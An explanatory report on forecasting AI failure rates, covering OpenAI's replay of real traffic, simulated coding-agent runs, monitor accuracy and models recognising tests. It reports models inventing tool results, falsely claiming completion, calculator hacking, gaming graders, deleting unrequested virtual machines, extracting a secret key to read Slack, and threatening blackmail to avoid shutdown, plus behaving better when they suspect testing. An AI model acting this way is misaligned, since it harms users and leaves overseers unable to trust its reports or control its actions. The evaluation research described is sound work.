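Drug companies have faced a similar choice between running more tests and finding better ones. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though laboratory screening became far faster and cheaper. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, suggest that a decline in how well laboratory tests predict results in patients may explain much of the increase.

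In one model of drug screening, each candidate drug has a test score and a true effect, and the two are correlated. The company keeps the candidates with the highest scores. When good candidates are rare, raising the correlation by 0.1 often improves the company's choices more than screening ten times as many candidates.

The effect is easy to see if the company simply picks the top scorer. With bell curves, the expected quality of its pick is

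expected quality = correlation × expected top score among n candidates

where both are in standard deviations above the average candidate. The top score among 1,000 candidates averages 3.24, and among 10,000 it averages 3.85. With a correlation of 0.5, screening 1,000 candidates produces a pick with an expected quality of 1.62, and screening 10,000 raises that to 1.93. A test with a correlation of 0.6 reaches 1.94 with only 1,000 candidates. In this case, a gain of 0.1 is worth a tenfold increase in screening.

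Adding the wrong kind of test can make decisions worse. Scannell and Bosley found that a second test could lower the share of good drugs among those chosen if it agreed closely with the first test but had little correlation with the outcome. The same could happen with agents if a new refund suite missed the same failures as the old one and good models failed it for irrelevant reasons.

The analogy with agents is weak in one important respect. A drug company screens thousands of candidates, most of them useless, whereas an agent developer usually chooses among a handful of models that all work fairly well. For the developer, more testing means more runs of each model. The relevant calculation is then

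correlation with outcome = validity × √reliability

Validity here is the correlation that the suite would have with the outcome if it had unlimited tasks, and reliability is how closely its actual scores match those unlimited-task scores. Suppose a suite has a validity of 0.5, and 200 tasks give it a reliability of 0.80:

| Validity | Tasks | Reliability | Correlation with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
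| 0.5 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

Raising the validity to 0.6 improves the correlation more than any number of extra tasks could. The argument for better tests is therefore at least as strong for agents as for drugs, though for a different reason. Extra tasks can only raise the correlation to the suite's validity, and this suite is already close to that limit.

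A developer would struggle to use this result in practice. Scannell and Bosley say that many people in drug discovery would consider a change of 0.1 in the correlation small or impossible to know. Agent developers know even less, because they rarely have an incident rate to compare with a test score. A higher correlation also only helps rank agents, and doesn't reduce the number of clean runs needed to rule out a rare failure.

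### Dividing 2,000 runs

If a developer can do 2,000 runs per model, the best way to divide them depends on whether the aim is to choose a model or to limit the risk of releasing one.

| | Choosing a model | Limiting risk |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks | 500 | 1,800 |
| Choice of tasks | Pass rates of 30% to 70% | Sampled to match expected use |
| Kinds of work | 10, with 50 tasks each | In proportion to expected use |
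| Task lengths | 5, with 100 tasks each | 1,200 short, 600 long |
| Scaffolds | 4 | Only the one for release |
| Repeat runs | None | 20 tasks, 10 more runs each |

To choose a model, evaluators run each of the 500 tasks once with each of the four scaffolds. If the variances were the same as HAL's, the ranking reliability would be 0.90. Using all 2,000 runs on different tasks of one kind, with one scaffold, would give 0.46. Ten kinds of work with one scaffold would give 0.76, and one kind with four scaffolds 0.61, so the design needs several kinds of work and several scaffolds. It includes five task lengths because a model that leads on short tasks may fall behind on long ones.

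Repeats would add almost nothing to this ranking. Running 250 tasks twice instead of 500 once would give a reliability no higher than 0.90, even if all of E were luck. If the developer had already chosen a scaffold, all 2,000 runs should use it, because the developer would be choosing among complete agents and any advantage from a good match between model and scaffold would be real.

Suppose that 90% of requests in deployment are short jobs and 10% are long ones, and that none of the 1,800 different tasks produces a harmful failure. The 3/n rule gives a 95% upper limit on the harmful failure rate of 1 in 400 for short jobs and 1 in 200 for long ones. The overall rate is highest if all the failures are in short jobs, which gives a limit of 0.9 × 1/400, or about 1 in 444. At 2 million runs a week, that limit allows up to 4,500 harmful failures a week.

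Matching the mix in use exactly, with 1,620 short jobs and 180 long ones, would improve the overall limit to 1 in 600, but the limit for long jobs would be only 1 in 60. Testing additional long jobs is worthwhile if their failures do more damage, as when an agent has two days of access to a company's database. But if a short run costs $2 and a long one $200, the 600 long runs would cost $120,000 and the 1,200 short ones $2,400. A developer who couldn't afford this would have to test fewer long jobs and accept a weaker limit for them.

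The 200 repeat runs are for finding faults to fix. The developer picks out the 20 trajectories that came closest to harm, such as one in which the agent prepared a refund before running the identity check, and runs each of those tasks ten more times. If the agent has a 20% chance of causing harm on such a task, ten runs have an 89% chance of showing it at least once. The repeat runs don't tighten the limit, because the developer chose the tasks for looking dangerous.

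## Forecasting failure rates by replaying real traffic

Past use is the easiest source of tasks that match expected use. Williams and colleagues used OpenAI's replay method, called deployment simulation, to forecast how often new ChatGPT models would fail in each of 20 ways. They then counted the failures in real conversations after release. Their study is the most direct test so far of whether pre-release measurements can predict a model's failure rates in use.

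### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.
4. The developer adds any such failures to its list, fixes the graders' instructions and counts each kind of failure in the new replies. The share of replies with a given failure is the forecast.
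5. After release, the same graders count the same failures in the new model's real conversations.

When asked to do arithmetic, such as finding 17.5% of $86, GPT-5.1 sometimes typed the calculation into its browser tool and behaved as though it had run a search. OpenAI calls this failure calculator hacking. Few people writing a test suite would think to check for it, but users often ask for arithmetic, so a large sample of their messages will include cases that trigger it.

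The new model writes only one reply, following the old model's earlier replies, so the forecast leaves out anything that depends on how a conversation with the new model would develop. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not noticeably improve the estimates.

### What the study covered

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, from a two-week period starting a week after its release, and about 200,000 were with each of the other models. The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, coding agents, software that calls the models directly, and any conversation with an attached file.

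Eleven of the 20 failures were types of content that OpenAI's rules forbid, such as hate speech or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a tool call or claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking graded every reply, and for the second group it also read the model's reasoning.

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two alternatives. The first was a naive forecast that failure rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The second used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI reports results on these prompts in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. To turn these results into rates, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each type of failure, relating three earlier models' scores on the prompts to their failure rates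 in use. They could do this for only nine kinds of forbidden content.

The researchers publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release in March 2026. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two errors in the rival forecasts. One error had made the "no change" forecast for invented facts look much worse than it was.

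| GPT-5.4 forecasts | Better than assuming no change | Better than challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 11 of 20 failures (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| Revised after release, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, with rivals corrected | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

Here p is the chance of an average advantage at least this large if the two methods were equally good. The forecasts registered before release had no statistically clear advantage over either rival. The final comparison with challenging prompts favours the simulation, but Williams and colleagues made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat this result as confirmation.

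### Hits and misses

Individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 ranged from very good to very bad. These are failures per 100,000 replies:

| Failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asks for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
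| Presents invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. But it predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, and instead it became three times as common, so the forecast was 21 times too low. Chance can't explain an error of that size, because 200,000 replies would contain about 70 cases at the true rate, and the forecast corresponds to about three.

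Across all 20 failures and three releases (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a failure that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be about 7 or 15 times in 100,000.

For the nine kinds of forbidden content that challenging prompts also covered, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. Williams and colleagues found that the simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%) and challenging prompts 7 (54%). Only four of the changes came from GPT-5.4, and the rest from analyses of models already in use. The simulation predicted the direction of all four GPT-5.4 changes, and challenging prompts predicted two.

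Three of the challenging prompts' six wrong predictions involved extremism. None of the models had produced extremist content in response to these prompts, so the prompts predicted no change each time. Excluding extremism narrows the gap, with the simulation right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7. When rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the prompts in 9, neither much better than chance.

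Before release, nobody knows which rates will change a lot, so a developer can't count on being right 92% of the time. It needs to know how often large *predicted* changes are in the right direction. In the published figures for the nine kinds of content, 10 of the 12 predicted changes of at least 1.5-fold were in the right direction. That is still good, though the sample is small.

### A high correlation with little advantage

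The forecasts could have a correlation of 0.91 and still do no better overall than assuming no change because some failures are far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the rates range from about 2 to more than 300 per 100,000 replies. Any forecast that separates common failures from rare ones will have a high correlation, and last year's rates do that too. Calculated from the published GPT-5.4 figures, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

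Many rates also hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which makes a forecast of "no change" hard to beat. The simulation had a smaller error than that forecast for only three of the nine failures whose rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5, but for eight of the 11 that changed more. Williams and colleagues attribute this pattern partly to a fixed bias in the simulation, which matters most when the real change is small.

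The registered scoring rule also gives far more weight to common failures. It scores each forecast by how probable the forecast made the observed count. For rare failures, the penalty per reply compared with a perfect forecast is approximately

penalty = q × ln(q/p) − q + p

where q is the actual rate and p is the forecast. Forecasting half the true rate costs about 0.19 × q, so the same twofold error costs 100 times as much for a failure that occurs 300 times in 100,000 replies as for one that occurs 3 times. As a result, the forecast for invented facts, which was 2.5 times too low, cost more than the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. Without invented facts, the simulation would have beaten "no change" on average.

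The skill score used earlier for the refund agent gives equal weight to errors of the same factor. On the GPT-5.4 figures, the simulation scores about 0.05, barely better than assuming no change. Excluding calculator hacking, it scores about 0.23. By either measure, the simulation was mainly useful for warning of large changes, and a few serious errors cancelled most of its advantage.

### Where the largest errors came from

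A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people have different conversations with the new model. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues separated these causes by having it answer messages from its own real conversations as well as from GPT-5.2's.

In an invented example, a new model fails in 30 of every 100,000 real replies. In simulation, it fails 10 times per 100,000 replies on the same kind of conversations and 12 times on the old model's conversations. The gap between 30 and 10 must come from differences between the simulated and real environments, because the model and the kind of conversations are the same. The gap between 10 and 12 comes from the change in conversations. The two errors partly cancel, but the real rate is still 2.5 times the forecast of 12.

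For GPT-5.4, the simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Since the two sources of error multiply, the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from what serves real users. They say they have since fixed this.

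Changes in the conversations also affected the forecasts, and fresher data might help. The GPT-5.2 conversations dated from December and January, but the GPT-5.4 outcomes came from mid-March. The rate of a typical failure varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next. Changes to the instructions OpenAI gives its models may explain some of that variation.

A developer can cancel part of the environmental error before release by running the old model through the simulation too. If the simulation halves the failure rate of both models, the ratio between them will still be right. The forecast then becomes

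forecast = old model's actual rate × (new model's simulated rate / old model's simulated rate)

Applying this correction to the nine kinds of forbidden content would have reduced the average error for GPT-5.4 only slightly, from a factor of about 1.5 to about 1.4. The correction would fail if the new model responded differently to whatever is unrealistic in the simulation.

### Searching for unlisted failures

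Williams and colleagues knew of only one important new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT over this period, calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1. Their automated audit detected it in simulated GPT-5.1 conversations. However, they ran the audit after the failure was known, and calculator hacking was fairly common in GPT-5.1, so this is limited evidence that the audit would catch something new and less frequent.

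They also predicted that GPT-5.4 would introduce no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurring more often than about 1 in 35,000 replies, and the audit of its real conversations found none. This limit is much weaker than the 1 in 233,000 that the 3/n rule would give for 700,000 replies, because they assumed the audit would detect a new kind of failure only if it occurred at least ten times. A failure with a rate of 1 in 35,000 would occur about 20 times in 700,000 replies, with only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten unknown kinds of failure at that rate, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%.

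This calculation assumes that the audit always detects a failure that occurs ten times. A failure that looks like ordinary good behaviour in the audit could occur thousands of times without anyone noticing.

### Forecasts for later ChatGPT models

OpenAI has kept using the method, but its forecasts have been hard to check. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes forecasts for real use and warns that some may be significantly biased. When GPT-5.6 came out in July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explained that the simulation had changed too much to compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly with the actual rates.

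The harassment forecasts suggest that such changes can be large. The forecast was 56 violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5 and 8.6 for the main GPT-5.6 model, called Sol. But OpenAI expected Sol to produce about as much forbidden content overall as GPT-5.5, so most of that difference probably comes from changes in measurement. A developer could avoid this problem by keeping a working copy of the old graders and software until it has checked the forecasts made with them.

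For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared one simulation with another. Before releasing Sol, it also measured the environment's error by having GPT-5.5 answer messages from GPT-5.5's own past conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Chance could explain most of the errors for forbidden content, but it could not explain several of the errors for misaligned behaviour.

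The simulation predicted four statistically clear changes, including 40% more forbidden sexual content and about 30% fewer false claims of having completed a task. OpenAI counted a change as clear if chance would produce one at least that large no more than 10% of the time, and did not adjust for testing 20 types of failure. Even if nothing had changed, about two of the 20 would pass that threshold by chance.

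### Replaying a coding agent's work

A chat reply is easy to regenerate because most of what the model needs is in the conversation. A coding agent also needs files, servers and network services, which may have changed since the original run. Rebuilding them all as they were is often impractical, and running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to forecast.

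Williams and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. When the agent tries to run a command, this simulator writes the response that the real tool might have given. It has four aids:

- the original run, so it can return the same result when the new agent makes the same call, or reproduce a temporary server failure
- the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where it can execute commands that need no outside connection
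- a searchable database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

They tested the simulator on about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees, chosen at random from those with a complete copy of the code. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and GPT-5.5 redid the last turn of each run, which could include a series of tool calls. They measured realism by giving a judge based on GPT-5.4 the shared beginning of a run and two endings, one real and one simulated, and having it pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the aids and 49.5% when the simulator had all four. Random guessing would give 50%.

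A score close to 50% shows only that this judge couldn't tell the endings apart. AI agents had refined the simulator's and the judge's instructions against each other over eight rounds, so the simulator might be less convincing to a different judge. Two sets of runs can also look equally realistic while containing different numbers of failures. A better check is to compare how often GPT-5.4 fails in the simulation with how often it failed in real work. OpenAI found that the rates of misaligned behaviour were just about within the margins of error. This suggests that the environment is realistic, but it doesn't test a forecast for a new model.

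OpenAI has since published forecasts for its own staff's use of three coding agents. The forecasts focus on "severity 3" actions, which a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Examples include deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system.

| New agent | Forecast for severity 3 | Simulated ending judged real | Check against real use |
|---|---|---|---|
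| GPT-5.5 | 0.01%, the same as GPT-5.4 | 47.5% | None in the next system card |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | More often than GPT-5.5 | 42% | Similar increase, no figures given |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.063%, against 0.135% for GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.6% | Not yet possible at release |

The GPT-5.6 Sol result is the closest OpenAI has come to validating an agent forecast. OpenAI reports that severity 3 actions increased by an amount similar to the forecast when its staff began using Sol, but it gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how close the forecast was. In one real case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work.

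The simulation for GPT-6 Astra covered 54,218 tasks, each attempted by both Astra and Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 34 flags at severity 3 for Astra and 73 for Sol. With counts this small, a reduction of anywhere from about 30% to 70% is plausible. Astra searched for login credentials more often than Sol, even though its total was lower. In one simulated task, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In 9.6% of the simulated runs, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested, compared with 0.76% of the original runs by various models. This difference makes Astra's lower failure rate harder to interpret.

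These forecasts also depend on a monitor that recognises serious failures. OpenAI found that its monitor flagged known severity 3 cases 97.6% of the time, but the company had only 21 such cases from real use. When researchers removed the description of one kind of failure from the monitor's instructions, the monitor gave fewer than half of those failures a severity of 3, although it still rated 95% of them at 2 or above. If a new agent fails in a new way, the monitor could underrate those failures and make the agent's severity 3 rate look too low.

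### Using public conversations

Outside evaluators can't access users' private conversations with a developer's models. WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats, could be a substitute. People agreed to share these chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024.

Williams and colleagues had each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies for 100,000 WildChat conversations. Forecasts of failure rates based on these replies were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the higher rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but still wrong in more than a third of comparisons.

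*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 failures. Of the forecasts, 95% were within a factor of 11 of the actual rates. Replaying WildChat conversations also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a similar rate to real use, even though the chats were more than a year older than the model. This is encouraging for outside auditors because the old chats contained none of the new model's behaviour.

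Sheahan and Carroll considered six of the failures most relevant to agents, such as inventing tool results or claiming to be working in the background. They report that forecast errors for these six were about 37 times larger than for the other failures. A few extreme misses may account for much of that figure, because the average error for all eight misaligned behaviours, including these six, was only a factor of 3.6. The WildChat sample contained little that resembled an agent's work, since about two-thirds of its conversations had no more than two user messages and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

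Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for one type of failure, presenting uncertain information as certain.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies by how often GPT-5.4 found anything wrong with their replies. A ranking from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour, included 11 of these models and agreed on the order of 53 of their 55 pairs.

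However, nobody could compare the ranking with actual failure rates at the other companies. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that Petri's overall score may largely reflect common mistakes instead of the dangerous behaviour it targets. The judge, an OpenAI model, might also favour OpenAI models. Replacing it with another OpenAI model hardly changed the order, but that check wouldn't reveal a bias that both judges share.

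### What a replayed message leaves out

All the published comparisons with real use come from OpenAI and cover its own models. An outside group could repeat the WildChat simulations, but it would need private data to check the forecasts. Williams and colleagues encourage other developers to run similar tests on their own traffic.

The same graders counted failures before and after release, so the study tests how well forecasts match the graders' counts, which may differ from how often the models really failed. Graders that judge intent from a model's written reasoning will also become less accurate if future models reveal less of their reasoning.

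The validated forecasts cover single chat replies, and the agent forecasts cover only the last turn of a run. These agent tests miss any bad plan a new agent would make in its first hour, because the new agent takes over from an older agent's work. It may also inherit the older agent's mistakes. In the running-total experiments, a history full of errors made models less accurate, so the new agent might fail more or less often than it would in a run of its own. To forecast failures over a two-day job, a developer would have to simulate the whole job from the first instruction, including the people and systems that respond to the agent.

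Past traffic also predicts failures poorly when a new model can do things the old one couldn't. Suppose a shop's current agent can only look up orders, but its replacement can issue refunds. Many customers in past conversations asked for refunds, but the agent couldn't issue them, so thieves would have had little reason to try to trick it. The developer could add a simulated refund tool to the old conversations, but would still have to guess how customers and thieves would behave once they knew the agent could issue refunds.

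Comparing models on rare failures takes far more replays than the study used. A developer needs to see roughly 80 failures from the better model and 120 from the worse one to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1.5-fold difference in failure rates from random variation. If the better model fails in 1 of 20,000 replies, that takes about 1.6 million replays per model. Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling, which could reduce the number of replays but would not help with failures that arise only from requests users have never been able to make.

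## Tests that the model recognises as tests

Developers replay real traffic partly to give models fewer signs that they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the failure rate measured in tests will be lower than the rate in deployment.

Researchers use "evaluation awareness" for three different things:

- A model can tell a test from real use when somebody asks it.
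- It mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test.
- It acts differently because it takes the situation to be a test.

Recognising a test directly biases a forecast only if it changes the model's behaviour. An ability to recognise tests shows only that such a change is possible. Unprompted mentions of being tested show that the model considered the possibility in those runs, but a lack of mentions proves little, because a model can respond to a clue without writing about it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the model as among the most capable the company has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning.

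### What GPT-5.2 could recognise

Williams and colleagues collected three kinds of records from GPT-5.2: runs on conventional test suites, real ChatGPT conversations, and replays in which it responded again to its own past conversations. A fresh copy of GPT-5.2 read each record and classified it as real traffic or an evaluation. Other copies searched the original reasoning for statements that the model was in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. They also searched for "metagaming", which is reasoning about graders, rewards or oversight outside the task.

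| Source of the record | Classified as a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test unprompted | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |
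| AIME (maths questions) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions) | 98.9% | 0% | 0.8% |

(Scheming tests look for deception and sabotage. Reward hacking is getting a good score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task.)

The classifying copy mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. The copy read each record afterwards and had to choose an answer, so although the figures show that the clues were present, they don't show that GPT-5.2 used them while it worked.

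The 26.8% for scheming tests comes almost entirely from one of the 15 tests in that group, in which GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in 44% of about 6,000 runs. In eight of the other tests, it never did so, although the classifier identified at least 99.7% of the runs in each as tests. A developer who only searched the model's reasoning would have concluded that those eight tests looked real.

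Replayed conversations were close to real ones on all three measures, but in this test GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a forecast, a new model continues an older model's conversations and might detect that the earlier replies are unlike its own.

### What a change in behaviour would do to a forecast

Let a be the share of runs that an agent treats as tests. Then

failure rate = a × (failure rate when it treats the run as a test) + (1 − a) × (failure rate when it does not)

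Suppose an agent treats as tests exactly the share of runs that GPT-5.2 could identify. The old model in this invented example behaves the same either way, while the new one is ten times more careful when it suspects a test. The figures are failures per 10,000 runs:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| When it treats a run as a test | 10 | 2 |
| When it does not | 10 | 20 |
| On a conventional suite (a = 99%) | 10 | 2.2 |
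| On replayed traffic (a = 5.1%) | 10 | 19.1 |
| In real use (a = 5.4%) | 10 | 19.0 |

The conventional suite puts the new model's failure rate almost nine times too low, and shows a large improvement when failures have nearly doubled. Replay gives almost the right answer even though the agent still treats some replayed conversations as tests, because it treats about as many real ones the same way. A test can therefore be accurate even if the model sometimes recognises it, as long as the model mistakes real use for a test about as often.

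### Correlations in GPT-5 and o3

It is harder to establish whether real models behave like the new model in the table. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* covers tests for deception run before GPT-5's release. GPT-5 reasoned about how the test would be graded in 48% of runs and showed awareness that it was in an alignment test in 14.4%. It showed this awareness in only 7.2% of the runs where it deceived, so it was half as likely to deceive in a run with such awareness as in an average run.

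GPT-5 deceived less often in runs where it showed awareness of being tested. Apollo first took this as a sign that the model behaves well because it notices tests, but later withdrew that interpretation. Within most individual test environments, awareness and deception had no significant relationship. The overall pattern came from differences between environments. An invented example shows how this can happen. A model is run 1,000 times on each of two tests. On an obvious test with little temptation, it mentions the test in 30% of runs and deceives in 1%. On a subtler test with more temptation, it mentions the test in 2% of runs and deceives in 5%. Within each test, it deceives at the same rate whether or not it mentions the test. Yet in the pooled data, it deceives in 1.3% of the runs that mention a test and 3.3% of the rest.

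In one of Apollo's environments, GPT-5 was more likely to break a rule covertly when it showed awareness of being tested. Apollo noticed that the model reasoned much more deeply about the ethical conflict in the runs where it broke the rule, which would also give it more opportunity to mention a test.

A model can become more aware of tests without behaving better. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI followed its o3 model through a stretch of capability training, before any safety training. The share of runs on Apollo's alignment tests in which o3 mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In many of those tests, its rate of misaligned actions stayed about the same or increased. This may be partly because a model can recognise a test but misjudge which behaviour earns a good grade.

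OpenAI then compared o3 at the end of that training with the version it released. In a test that tempts the model to falsify safety logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test where a high score would count against the model, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The log result suggests that safety training worked, although OpenAI can't yet tell whether o3 stopped thinking about graders or only stopped writing about them.

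### Telling the model that it is in a test

To measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, researchers have to change that awareness and keep everything else the same. The simplest way is to tell the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

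This result comes from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds up, traps like this can give the wrong ranking of models as well as the wrong cheating rates. Across a suite of similar traps, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model, in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary coding task with flawed grading, and peralice's impression is that it exploits weak graders and overstates its results about as often as Opus 5.5. A buyer who relied on the traps would expect Opus 5.5 to cheat three times as often as Fable 5.2, but that difference might not appear in ordinary work.

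### Suppressing awareness inside the model

Anthropic has tried a more direct method. Its researchers look for patterns in a model's internal activity that represent ideas such as "fake" or "this is a test", weaken or switch off those patterns, and rerun the tests.

In 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to recognising tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model then mentioned tests much less often and showed more misaligned behaviour in some cases, but still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that test awareness explained only part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over them. The company later returned to a scenario in which an email assistant can blackmail an executive to avoid a shutdown. According to NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching*,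 Sonnet 4.5 never threatened blackmail in its normal state, but sometimes did once researchers had switched off patterns for concepts such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario".

The effects on newer models were smaller or narrower. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated modestly more with misuse and with harmful instructions from operators, with limited effects on other tests, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports a similar pattern, with little change in deception or power-seeking. Even with its awareness suppressed, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did normally.

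For Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview, the tests apparently showed the right direction of change, since each model still did at least as well as its predecessors after the intervention. The measured failure rates were probably too low, though, and a developer could not correct them using descriptions as vague as "modest" and "some of the time". The true effect could also be larger. Mowshowitz notes that suppressing Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested made the model mention it less but often had little effect on unspoken awareness.

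A more serious objection is that switching off a pattern may do more than remove suspicion. A model with a weakened notion of "fake" might also be worse at spotting a forged invoice or a scammer's cover story. It would then assist with more misuse because it had lost a skill it needs in real use, and the original test result would have been fair. Anthropic itself suggests that asking whether a situation is a test may be part of how Opus 4.6 recognises misuse. The results are consistent with this, because the increase was in cooperation with misuse.

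The narrowness of the effect counts against a cruder version of the objection, that suppression just damages the model, because general damage should have made deception worse too. The blackmail result is also hard to explain as a failure to spot misuse, since the model came up with the threat itself, but this is only one scenario.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's alternative explanation should be fairly easy to test. One way would be to suppress the same patterns while the model answers real misuse attempts from past traffic. If its cooperation rises as much as it did in the artificial scenarios, the patterns also make it less cooperative with misuse in real use, and the original forecast was sound. If cooperation rises only in the artificial scenarios, the forecast was too low. Researchers would also need to suppress unrelated patterns by a similar amount, to see how much any such interference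 changes behaviour.

Telling the model about the test, as peralice did, does not change its internals. However, a sentence about measuring behaviour may act as a hint to behave well. The sentence did not change Fable 5.1's behaviour, which suggests that the hint is weak, unless Fable 5.2 is more sensitive to such hints.

### The newest Claude models

Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model released in November 2026, voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

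Anthropic also looks for awareness that the model doesn't voice. An investigator with access to the model's internals reviews each transcript from the company's automated behavioural audit, and a judge decides whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. The judge found that it did in 32% of transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, according to figures collected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 had the best audit scores of any model up to its release in September.

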